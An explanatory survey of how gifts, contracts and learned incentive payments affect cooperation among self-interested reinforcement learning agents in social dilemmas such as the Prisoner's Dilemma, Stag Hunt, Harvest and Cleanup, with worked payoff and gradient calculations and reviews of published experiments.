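# Contracts, gifts and learned incentives for cooperation among self-interested learning agents

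## Social dilemmas among learning agents, and what stable cooperation means

In a social dilemma, all agents do better if all cooperate, but each gains by acting selfishly or fears being exploited if it does not. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat profits from a larger catch, but the stock collapses if every boat takes one. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied social dilemmas in people and animals. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also studied them in self-interested learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to increase their own reward and have no built-in concern for others. These agents often settle on behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

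Researchers have tried to change this outcome by letting agents give each other reward, letting them sign binding agreements to transfer reward, and having an agent or an outside planner learn which incentives to give. Each approach leaves the agents selfish and changes the rewards for their actions. Sustaining the resulting cooperation while the agents keep learning, and after the incentives stop, is a separate problem from producing it. How hard it is to sustain cooperation depends largely on the underlying game.

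### The running example: a Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives as standard a version in which each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0.

If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant action, one that earns an agent more than any other action whatever the others do. If both agents defect, their welfare (the sum of all agents' rewards) is 2, compared with 6 if both cooperate. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that switches from defection to cooperation lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by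 3.

Researchers write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the payoff of mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of defecting against a cooperator, and S for the "sucker" payoff of cooperating with a defector. A two-player game is a social dilemma if R exceeds P, S, and the average of T and S, and if the players have some reason to defect. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) quantifies two such reasons. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss an agent avoids by defecting against a defector. At least one must be positive in a social dilemma, and three classic games differ in whether greed, fear, or both are positive.

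The last column below lists each game's Nash equilibria, except those in which agents randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |
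| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |

Of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, only Stag Hunt has mutual cooperation as an equilibrium without added payments. Mutual cooperation gives each Stag Hunt player 4, and defecting cannot give more, so a player's only reason to defect is doubt that its partner will cooperate. If that doubt is removed, no further payment is needed. In the other two games, an agent does better by defecting even when it is certain that its partner will cooperate.

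*Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions for a social dilemma separately for each agent, so two agents with quite different payoffs can face the same dilemma.

### How independent learners drift to defection

The table reduces cooperation to a single choice, but most experiments with learning agents use a Markov game, which extends the choice over time. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each agent at each step. An agent often observes only part of the state. Its policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. The agent tries to maximise its own return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. A matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with one state and one move.

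In a policy-gradient method, the policy has adjustable parameters, θ. The agent estimates from play how its expected return V would change if it altered each parameter slightly, then takes a small step in the direction that increases V, updating θ to θ + η∇V, where η is the learning rate. In practice, this makes actions more likely when better returns follow them. The learners are independent in the sense that Leibo and colleagues describe, meaning that each treats the others as part of its environment and does not reason about their learning.

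A small calculation shows where this leads. Let the two agents of the running example cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives the first agent an expected reward of

V₁ = 1 − p₁ + 3p₂.

Agent 1 controls only p₁, and the slope of its expected reward in p₁ is −1 whatever the other agent does. Baumann and colleagues give each agent a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the gradient in θ is −p(1 − p). If both agents start at θ = 0, an even chance of cooperating, and use a learning rate of 1, each cooperates with probability 0.438 after one update and 0.378 after two. Each agent's expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88 and then to 1.76, even though both follow their own gradients correctly. In the first update, cooperating less raised an agent's own reward by about 0.06, but the other agent's doing the same lowered it by about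 0.19. The steps become smaller as p approaches zero, but they never change direction.

The same algebra covers the other two games. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the slope of an agent's reward in its own probability of cooperating is −[q × greed + (1 − q) × fear]. In Stag Hunt the slope is 2q − 1, so learners move towards cooperation if the partner cooperates more than half the time and towards defection if it cooperates less than half the time. Two Stag Hunt learners that both start with a 0.25 probability of cooperating end in mutual defection, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the game. In Chicken the slope is 1 − 2q, and a small difference between the agents tends to grow until one defects and the other cooperates.

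When a game is repeated, an agent that remembers the last round can reward cooperation and punish defection. This creates many cooperative equilibria, but they can be hard to reach. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained policy-gradient learners with one round of memory and found robust cooperation only where the payoffs made cooperation dominant, which removes the dilemma. They attribute this to the simplicity of constant defection, which often gives it a larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also describes the cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard to reach through self-interested learning.

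Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out when the gradient favours cooperation. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. The partner's reciprocity is how much more likely it is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. One more unit of cooperation loses the agent c and returns b times that reciprocity, so the gradient favours cooperation only when the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. In the running example, c is 1 and b is 3, so the threshold is one third. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners at a threshold of one half. When all learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, it ended close to full cooperation, because slow learners kept their high reciprocity long enough for the others to gain from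 cooperating.

The one-shot learners calculated above always drift to defection. Agents with memory often do too, but some can learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following a gradient, can converge on Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

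*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models also defect. It put six model configurations into one-shot dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. All but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected consistently. The models did not update during play, so the finding concerns the dispositions they brought from training.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Two grid worlds recur in the experiments on gifts, contracts and learned incentives. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set out the rules for both in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Agents move around a map, see only the part of it near them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat.

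In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow in a field, while waste gathers in a river some distance away. At each step new waste appears with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Fewer apples grow as the waste builds up, and none grow once it reaches that limit. Each episode starts with the waste at the limit, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans the river. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and an agent can't eat apples while it is at the river. This makes Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something that everyone shares.

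Harvest is a commons dilemma in which agents are tempted to take too many apples. An apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many others remain within two squares: 0.05 per step with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. A bare patch stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. A cooperative agent leaves apples that it could eat now, at the risk that another agent will eat them.

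Neither world has a single "cooperate" action, so the researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperative and then measure what they earn. Hughes and colleagues trained some agents under restrictions that forced them to cooperate or to free-ride, and plotted the average reward of each type against the number of cooperators in the group. The plot can show both greed and fear. Greed is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when there are many cooperators, and fear if they do so when there are few. Unlike in the matrix games, defection is rewarded immediately but does its harm many steps later. An agent may therefore fail to cooperate because defection is in its interest, or because it has not learned to connect an empty orchard with its earlier actions. A payment for cleaning can help with both problems, so a rise in welfare alone does not show which one was present.

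The rules vary between versions, which matters when comparing results. The original agents could fine one another with a beam that reduced the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the worlds to run on graphics processors, with different layouts and three forms of Harvest. In some of these forms, agents can defend a room of apples against intruders. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) adds hidden rules that agents must discover, and every team of language models tested in its Harvest variant eventually exhausted the apples.

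### Three tests of stable cooperation

Nash equilibrium is a weak standard in games that unfold over time, because it permits empty threats. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example from Cleanup. Suppose one agent's policy is never to clean, even under a contract that rewards cleaning, and the other agent therefore never proposes the contract. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the contract were in force, the first agent would do better to clean, so its refusal is not credible. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the agents' policies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points those policies would never lead to.

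Claims that a mechanism makes cooperation "stable" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

A mechanism passes the equilibrium test if cooperation is in each agent's own interest while the mechanism is in force. One can often check this on paper by adding the payments to the payoffs and looking for a profitable deviation.

Cooperation passes the continued-learning test if it lasts while agents keep updating with the mechanism in force. Passing the equilibrium test does not guarantee this. The Stag Hunt learners above moved away from an equilibrium because they started on the wrong side of the one-half threshold, and a mechanism that turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt has the same problem. Several equilibria may also remain under a mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues note that defecting throughout and refusing every contract is still subgame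 perfect in the contract mechanism they study.

Learning can even undo an existing cooperative arrangement. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), agents could simulate each other's choice before moving, and started close to a policy of cooperating when they predicted cooperation and defecting when they predicted defection. Against such a partner, the simple gradient pointed towards unconditional cooperation, which gives the partner no reason to cooperate.

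Cooperation passes the removal test if it lasts when agents keep learning after the mechanism is withdrawn. It can pass the continued-learning test while payments continue and still fail this one, because withdrawal restores the original payoffs and therefore the original gradient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that gradient points toward defection whatever the agents' current policies, but in Stag Hunt it points toward cooperation once agents cooperate often enough, so a temporary mechanism could in principle produce permanent cooperation. Baumann and colleagues included the removal test in their experiments by having a planner pay the learners for 4,000 episodes, then stop while they continued learning for another 4,000.

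Such a test has to run long enough for a slow decline to show. If a payment brings the one-parameter learners to 99 per cent cooperation and is then withdrawn, the pull towards defection, p(1 − p), starts at only 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its value at p = 0.5. The agents still cooperate 98 per cent of the time after 50 updates, but only half the time after about 110. An experimenter who stopped at 50 updates would report that cooperation had outlived the payments. One who froze the policies at withdrawal would see no decline, whether or not cooperation was stable.

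### The families of mechanism

The mechanisms differ in who gives up reward and how firmly they are bound to do so. A gift is a transfer that an agent chooses as an action, without committing to it beforehand. Under reward exchange, one of the baselines Guo and colleagues use, each agent keeps a set share of every reward it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. A contract is a rule for transfers, based on states or actions, that agents accept before play and are bound by during it. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version, the transfers are zero-sum, so total reward stays the same. An incentive function is a learned rule that maps what agents do to the extra reward or penalty they receive. The learner can be one of the agents or a planner, an outside party with a goal such as higher welfare.

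| Mechanism | Who pays | When the payer is committed | Who decides the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | the giver | never; it chooses afresh each time | the giver |
| Reward exchange | every agent, from its own rewards | before play | whoever fixes the share, usually the designer |
| Contract | the agents that the terms make liable | from acceptance until play ends | the proposer, subject to the others' consent |
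| Incentive function learned by an agent | that agent, if the design charges it for what it hands out | never; the function changes as the agent learns | the paying agent, through learning |
| Incentives from a planner | the planner, or the agents themselves if payments must sum to zero | only while the planner is active, at amounts it can revise | the planner, through learning |

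## Gifts of reward between agents

A simple way to change the payoffs in a social dilemma is to let agents give reward to one another whenever they choose. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this by adding a "give" action to each agent's existing actions. No rule specifies when to give, so the agents have to learn whether giving is worthwhile.

A gift here is a number added to the reward that the recipient learns from. As *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out, it does not provide a resource the recipient needs for its task. A gift doesn't enable the recipient to do anything new, so it affects behavior only through what agents learn from it.

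### Who pays for a gift

Lupu and Precup compare three gifting rules. Under zero-sum gifting, an agent that gives an amount g loses g, and the recipients together gain g. The agent may give as often as it likes.

Under a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with an allowance that it can only give away. A gift reduces the allowance but not the giver's own reward. Once the allowance runs out, the agent cannot give again until the next episode. Lupu and Precup liken this to a government paying companies to switch to green technology. A replenishable budget starts at zero and grows by a fixed fraction of the reward the agent collects from the environment. Gifts received do not add to this budget, so agents cannot use them to fund new gifts.

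With both kinds of budget, a gift increases the recipient's reward without reducing anyone else's. This makes total reward a poor measure of cooperation. Suppose both agents in the running example defect, and each gives the other 2 from a budget. Each ends up with 3, the same reward as if both had cooperated.

### Gifting in Harvest

Lupu and Precup tested the three rules in 2020 in a version of Harvest with ten agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. Agents could fire a tagging beam, which removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps but carried no direct reward or penalty. A gifting beam with the same range split a gift of 1 equally among the agents inside it. The fixed budget was 40 per episode, and the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected. Agents could not tell one another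 apart, so they could not single out those that had been generous or restrained. The results are averages over four sets of learning settings, each evaluated on ten episodes.

Without gifts, the agents collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training, when they stripped the map early and earned little. Agents with either kind of budget collapsed just as badly and for just as long. Zero-sum gifting, which deducts each gift from the giver's own reward, was the only rule that helped. With it, returns dipped only slightly and reached their best level at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the other groups.

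Generosity seems to explain little of this improvement. All four groups eventually preserved the apples by tagging one another, which kept the number of active harvesters down to what the map could support, and all ended with the same average number of untagged agents. The zero-sum agents learned to tag sooner, which Lupu and Precup attribute partly to exploration. Agents acted at random at the start of training, so they often gave gifts by accident, and under the zero-sum rule they lost reward if another agent was in range. Tagging whoever stood in front of them prevented this loss. By the time apples ran short, these agents aimed well, and for most of the collapse period they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts.

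Gifting rates fell towards zero during training under all three rules. Early on, zero-sum agents gave away more than they earned from apples, which left them with negative returns. Rates stayed slightly higher under the budgets, but only because agents used "give" to wait once they had nothing left to hand out. Lupu and Precup explain the decline as a best response, since an agent does better to accept what others give and spend its own time gathering apples. That holds even under the budgets, where a gift doesn't reduce the giver's reward but still uses up a step.

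Lupu and Precup also took policies saved at intervals during training and ran them with tagging and gifting disabled. All the groups did badly, and none returned to sustainable harvesting after turning greedy. The zero-sum agents turned greedy more slowly, between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, which Lupu and Precup read as a sign that gifts had encouraged restraint for a time. Because the agents did no further learning and lost tagging along with gifts, the test does not show how they would adapt to losing gifts alone. The results do suggest that the power to remove competitors finally preserved the apples.

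Later results for gifting in Harvest were weaker. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) ran zero-sum and replenishable gifting 20 times each with groups of six and twelve agents. Agents with gifts did about as well as agents without them in groups of six and slightly better in groups of twelve, but in the larger groups their results then gradually declined. Phan and colleagues attribute this decline to agents tagging each other to take all the apples. The agents could still give gifts throughout, so the limited cooperation they achieved failed the continued-learning test.

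### Why nobody gives in equilibrium

The fading of gifts in Harvest has a simple counterpart in one-shot games. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that zero-sum gifts leave the pure equilibria of any such game unchanged. (In a pure equilibrium, no agent randomises.) Each of N agents chooses a game action and a gift at the same time as the others, and each gift is divided equally among the other agents. Agent i's payoff is then

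game payoff − gᵢ + (sum of the others' gifts)/(N − 1),

where gᵢ is the amount it gives.

If agent i keeps its game action but gives nothing, its game payoff stays the same, because gifts do not enter the game. The amount it receives also stays the same, because the others have already made their choices. Its total payoff therefore rises by exactly gᵢ, whatever the others do. This means that giving nothing strictly dominates giving, so no equilibrium can include a positive gift.

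The game actions in equilibrium are also the same as before. If nobody gives, every agent receives its original game payoff. An agent that could gain by changing its action in the original game can make the same change here, so gifting creates no new equilibria. The original equilibria also remain, because an agent that could not gain by changing its action cannot gain by adding a gift, which only lowers its payoff. The dominance argument also rules out gifts in equilibria where agents randomise, because agents never play a strictly dominated action in any Nash equilibrium.

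The table applies this to the running example with a gift of 2. Each entry is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates and gives | Partner defects and gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate and give | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect and give | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

Defecting without giving earns the most in every column. A larger gift would not help, because a gift received adds the same amount to cooperating as to defecting, and defecting still earns 1 more. When gifts come from a budget, an agent no longer loses reward by giving, but defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating. Gifts cannot make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma under any of the three rules. A contract can do better because it binds the giver to terms that depend on the other agent's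 action, and gifting is a natural baseline for measuring how much this helps.

Gifting did not sustain cooperation in experiments with repeated play. Phan and colleagues' agents played 150 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma per episode, and under both gifting rules they ended in mutual defection, as did agents without gifts. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Q-learners that use simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. Over 15 runs, agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and settled on mutual defection. A budget of ten gifts per episode produced brief phases of cooperation but poor results overall.

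The proof does not strictly cover these repeated games, because an agent could give in one round in response to what its partner did in an earlier one, and such gifts can create new equilibria. However, the agents in these experiments had to discover such a strategy by themselves, and Kölle and colleagues' agents could not observe gifts directly.

### Gifts in Stag Hunt

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in games where cooperation is already an equilibrium but learners often fail to reach it. In their version of Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt together earn 2 each, and an agent that forages earns 1 whatever its partner does. An agent that hunts alone receives −2, −6 or −10 in the low-, medium- and high-risk versions of the game. Hunting earns more on average than foraging only if the partner hunts more than 3/4, 7/8 or 11/12 of the time, respectively. Most pairs of learners start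 out hunting much less often than that.

Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own deep Q-network and let it make gifts of 10, which is large compared with the payoff of 2 for a successful hunt. They trained 1,024 randomly initialised runs of each game, with and without gifts, and counted how many reached the equilibrium with the highest total reward. In the three- and four-player games, each agent played every other agent at medium risk. In the repeated game, two agents played ten medium-risk rounds and saw each other's last action.

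| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk Stag Hunt | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium-risk Stag Hunt | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low-risk Stag Hunt | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three-player Stag Hunt | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four-player Stag Hunt | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Repeated Stag Hunt | 0.0% | 19.7% |

The gains at medium and high risk are much too large to be due to chance. The fall at low risk is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder at low risk, and that the added uncertainty favours foraging. Even where gifts helped most, roughly four runs in five failed to reach the cooperative equilibrium, and with four players more than nine in ten failed.

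Wang and colleagues also studied learners that follow the exact gradient of their expected reward, which removes the noise of trial and error. They gave each agent four actions (hunt, forage, hunt and give, forage and give) and computed which starting policies led to which equilibrium. Adding gifts enlarged the basin of attraction of mutual hunting, and it grew further when agents could give more. Gifts helped at every size they tried, from 1 to 20, and at all three levels of risk.

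In an appendix, Wang and colleagues follow one training run in which both agents started with a strong tendency to give. Gifts became rarer during training and disappeared by the end, while the agents learned to hunt together. The dominance proof would lead one to expect gifts to fade. The researchers chose a run that ended well, so it illustrates the fading but doesn't show how often gifts lead to hunting.

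The agents have already stopped giving by the time they reach mutual hunting, so disabling the "give" action for the removal test would take nothing away from them. The payoffs of Stag Hunt alone are enough to keep them hunting.

In a more recent experiment, Kölle and colleagues tested gifts of 1 in a low-risk repeated Stag Hunt, and their zero-sum agents did not learn to hunt after seeing their partner cooperate. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Wang and colleagues also found no benefit at low risk and report that gifts have to be larger when the risk is higher.

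### Do gifts make hunting less risky?

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to gifts reducing risk. They argue that a gift encourages the recipient to try hunting because it would lose less if it hunted alone. The arithmetic does not support this, because the gift adds the same amount whether the recipient hunts or forages. At medium risk, an agent whose partner forages gets −6 for hunting and 1 for foraging. If the partner also gives it 10, it gets 4 for hunting and 11 for foraging. Its payoff for hunting alone is no longer negative, but it is still 7 less than its payoff for foraging.

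The same is true if the partner hunts and gives. The agent then gets 12 for hunting and 11 for foraging, a difference of 1, as without the gift. The agent gets the gift whichever action it takes, so the gift cannot make one action more attractive than the other. A payment made only for hunting could, because an agent that foraged would not receive it.

A gift of this kind could still matter to an agent that disliked losses in themselves, such as one that avoided any action that might leave it with a negative reward. The agents in these experiments maximise expected reward and have no such preference. Wang and colleagues also found that larger gifts are needed when an agent loses more reward by hunting alone, and they take this as support for their account. That pattern could have other causes, including one suggested by the policy gradient.

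### What the gradient does with a gift

The exact-gradient learners use a softmax policy. Each action has a score, called a logit, and the probability of an action is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all actions. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how these logits move in a matrix game:

change in the logit of action j = η × Pⱼ × (Qⱼ − V).

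Here η is the learning rate, Pⱼ is the probability of the action, Qⱼ is its expected payoff against the partner's current policy, and V is the agent's average payoff over all its actions.

A gift from the partner raises every Qⱼ and V by the same amount, so it cancels out of the formula. On average, receiving gifts therefore has no effect on what these learners learn. But the cost of an agent's own gifts lowers the payoff of the two actions that include giving, which lowers the average V and so raises the payoffs of the other two actions relative to it. Hunting without a gift and foraging without a gift both benefit, but the more common of the two gains more because of the factor Pⱼ.

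In this example, two medium-risk agents each hunt 80 per cent of the time and give 25 per cent of the time, whether they hunt or forage. Since 80 per cent is below the threshold of 7/8, foraging yields more reward on average. The table shows one agent's first update with a learning rate of 1. It leaves out gifts received because they cancel out.

| Action | Probability | Expected payoff | Payoff minus average | Change in logit |
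|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.60 | 0.4 | 2.38 | +1.43 |
| Forage | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.98 | +0.45 |
| Hunt and give | 0.20 | −9.6 | −7.62 | −1.52 |
| Forage and give | 0.05 | −9.0 | −7.02 | −0.35 |

Foraging has the higher payoff, but the logit for hunting rises three times as much because the agent hunts four times as often as it forages. After this one update, the agents hunt 90 per cent of the time and give 3 per cent of the time. They are now above the 7/8 threshold, where hunting has the higher payoff in the game itself, so they continue towards hunting. If they could not give, the same update would have reduced hunting from 80 to 77 per cent, and they would have ended up foraging.

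In general, the cost of giving adds

η × gift size × (share of the time the agent gives) × (P_hunt − P_forage)

to the amount by which the logit for hunting gains on the logit for foraging. In this expression P_hunt and P_forage refer to the actions without a gift. The push strengthens whichever of the two the agent already prefers, and it vanishes as the agent stops giving.

In Stag Hunt, the push favours cooperation. When two agents start alike and give equally often whether they hunt or forage, the push is towards foraging if they hunt less than half the time and towards hunting if they hunt more than half the time. The payoffs alone pull them towards foraging unless they hunt more than 7/8 of the time. The push therefore opposes the payoffs only between one half and 7/8, where it favours hunting, so every pair it redirects goes to the cooperative equilibrium.

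This also fits the link between gift size and risk. The push grows in proportion to the gift. When agents lose more by hunting alone, the pull towards foraging is stronger, so a larger gift is needed to overcome it. Both points hold even if gifts don't reduce anyone's risk.

The effect depends on the learning rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same logit formula and notes that it does not quite match the replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory. A natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, does match it. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes an update of this kind, which raises each logit in line with the value of its action, without the factor Pⱼ. The reward lost by giving then has no effect on how hunting compares with foraging. For the two agents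 above, one such update would reduce hunting from 80 to 69 per cent whether or not they could give. Gifts could still change how often agents hunt if agents gave more often with one action than with the other, because the decline in giving would then make that action rarer.

Exact gradients cannot explain all the results of the experiments, which used Q-learners. In Assurance, another game that Wang and colleagues tested, the share of runs that reached the better equilibrium rose from 56.8 to 63.3 per cent with gifts, although by the reasoning above it should have fallen. The agents in this game receive 2 each if both choose the better action, 1 each if both choose the worse one, and 0 if their choices differ. The better action therefore gives a higher expected payoff when the partner chooses it more than a third of the time. Gifts should push agents that choose the better action between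 a third and half of the time towards the worse one.

Noise is a possible explanation, because gifts cancel only on average and a learner updates from a limited number of plays. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that with a single sampled action, the logit of that action rises if the result was better than expected. An agent that receives a gift of 10 will therefore do more of whatever it was doing at the time, whether hunting or foraging. Q-learners use a different update, but an unexpected gift can distort their value estimates in a similar way. These shocks could change which behavior the agents settle on. At high risk, agents without gifts almost always end up foraging, so there is much more room for the shocks to increase hunting than to reduce it.

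The results in the table are at least consistent with this. Without gifts, success ranged from 0.0 to 25.4 per cent across the four two-player Stag Hunts. With gifts, it ranged from 19.0 to 22.0 per cent. If gifts worked by reducing risk, one might expect the riskier games to remain harder. Giving agents random bonuses of the same size and frequency, with no "give" action, would show how much of the effect comes from noise, but Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

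The gradient effect can temporarily increase cooperation even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is dominant. Suppose two softmax learners in the running example start by cooperating 80 per cent of the time and giving 10 in a quarter of their plays, equally often with either action. One update with a learning rate of 1 raises cooperation to 90 per cent. But the effect fades as the agents stop giving, and they then drift to mutual defection, as learners without gifts do.

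## Gifts that respond to what another agent did

In a one-shot game, an agent only loses by giving. When the same agents meet again, one can withhold its gift until its partner has cooperated, and the partner can stop cooperating if the gift doesn't arrive. The giver may then gain more from its partner's cooperation than it gave away.

### When paying a cooperator is worthwhile

Suppose the two agents of the running example play round after round, and each values a reward in the next round at δ times the same reward now, with δ between 0 and 1. In each round, both agents choose their actions and see what the other did, and then agent 1 may make a gift to agent 2. Agent 1 always defects, but gives g whenever agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 cooperates until agent 1 fails to give g in return, and then defects in every later round.

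Agent 2 gives up 1 by cooperating and receives g in the same round, so it is willing if g is at least 1. Agent 1 earns 4 − g per round while the arrangement lasts and 1 per round after it breaks down. If it withholds a payment, it saves g at once and loses 3 − g in every later round. It therefore does at least as well by paying if

g ≤ (3 − g) × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to g ≤ 3δ.

Each gift in effect secures one more round of cooperation, which is worth 3 to the giver but comes a round later. A gift that satisfies both agents exists only if δ is at least one third. At δ = 0.9, any gift from 1 to 2.7 satisfies both, and with a gift of 2 each agent earns 2 per round, twice what it would earn from mutual defection.

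The agents could also both cooperate and each pay the other 1 for doing so. The payments cancel, each agent earns 3, and the arrangement again needs a δ of at least one third. Mutual cooperation without gifts has the same requirement if each agent threatens to defect forever after a defection, so gifts don't lower the patience required here. Their only advantage is in the one-way arrangement, where just the giver has to be patient because the recipient gets its reward within the round.

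Learning agents rarely respond as sharply as agent 2. If a gift raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by ρ, and has no later effect, it is worth 3δρ to the giver. For independent learners ρ can be close to zero, since a recipient often changes its policy only after the episode has ended. The giver's return for that episode then includes the loss of the gift but no benefit from it. One remedy is to train the giver using the gift's effect on the other agent's learning update. Another is to set a fixed rule for when agents give and let them learn everything else.

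### Sharing reward with agents that helped

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) present LASE, a method in which an agent gives each partner a share of its own reward at every step. The size of the share depends on how much the partner's latest action seems to have helped.

The agent needs its own observation, its own reward and everyone's actions. One network estimates the return it can expect given what all the agents just did. Another guesses what a partner j can see and predicts how likely j was to take each action. With these the agent asks a counterfactual question: how would its prospects look if j had acted as it usually does, and everyone else had done the same as before? With N agents, the share for j is

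(estimated return given j's action − average estimated return over j's possible actions) / [(N − 1) × (estimate for j's best action − estimate for j's worst action)].

The average uses the predicted probabilities. If the result is negative, j gets nothing. The transfer is zero-sum, and each agent trains on what it keeps plus what it receives.

In the running example, suppose an agent cooperates and expects its partner to do so half the time. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3, which is 1.5 more than it expected. The partner's choice could have changed the agent's reward by 3, so the agent hands over 1.5/3, or half, of its reward, which is 1.5. If it had expected cooperation 90 per cent of the time, it would have handed over only 0.3. With two players, the share handed over after the partner cooperates is always 1 minus the predicted chance of cooperation.

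Gifts therefore shrink as partners become reliable, which limits how much the agents cooperate. Kong and colleagues derive an update rule for two players who predict each other correctly. With the payoffs of the running example, and both agents cooperating with probability p, the slope of an agent's reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is 3 − 4p. The slope is zero at p = 0.75, so the agents settle at 75 per cent cooperation and earn 2.5 each. Near full cooperation, the gifts almost vanish and the slope approaches −1, its value in the original game.

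Kong and colleagues also tested a version that treats all of a partner's actions as equally likely. In the running example, an agent would then always give half its reward to a cooperator. Two cooperators would still end up with 3 each, a lone defector and its partner with 2 each, and two defectors with 1 each. Cooperation would be dominant, because it would earn 1 more than defection whatever the partner did. Predicting the partner's actions reduces gifts, but in this example it also reduces cooperation by a quarter. In the larger games, agents using the simpler version gave away more and did somewhat worse.

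The experiments, from 2024, used five runs each. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents cooperated about 93 per cent of the time after 10,000 episodes, while learners without gifts defected. The update rule gives 83 per cent for the payoffs used. LASE agents also nearly reached the maximum reward in grid-world versions of Stag Hunt and of a snow-clearing game, where removing a drift gives each of the four agents a reward of 6 and subtracts 4 from the remover's reward.

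With eight agents and a larger map, they earned a total of 57 in Cleanup, compared with 0.1 for learners without gifts. In the snow-clearing game they earned 233, compared with 135. This was still well short of the 528 they would have earned by clearing all twelve drifts, if the rewards per drift stayed the same.

In a run of Cleanup with four agents, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, and the other three gave it more in gifts than they gave one another. In a separate test, Kong and colleagues put a single LASE agent among three learners that gave nothing. After 30,000 episodes, one of the three was cleaning, whereas a group made up only of such learners earned almost nothing. This is good evidence that the gifts changed the behaviour of agents that were free to ignore them.

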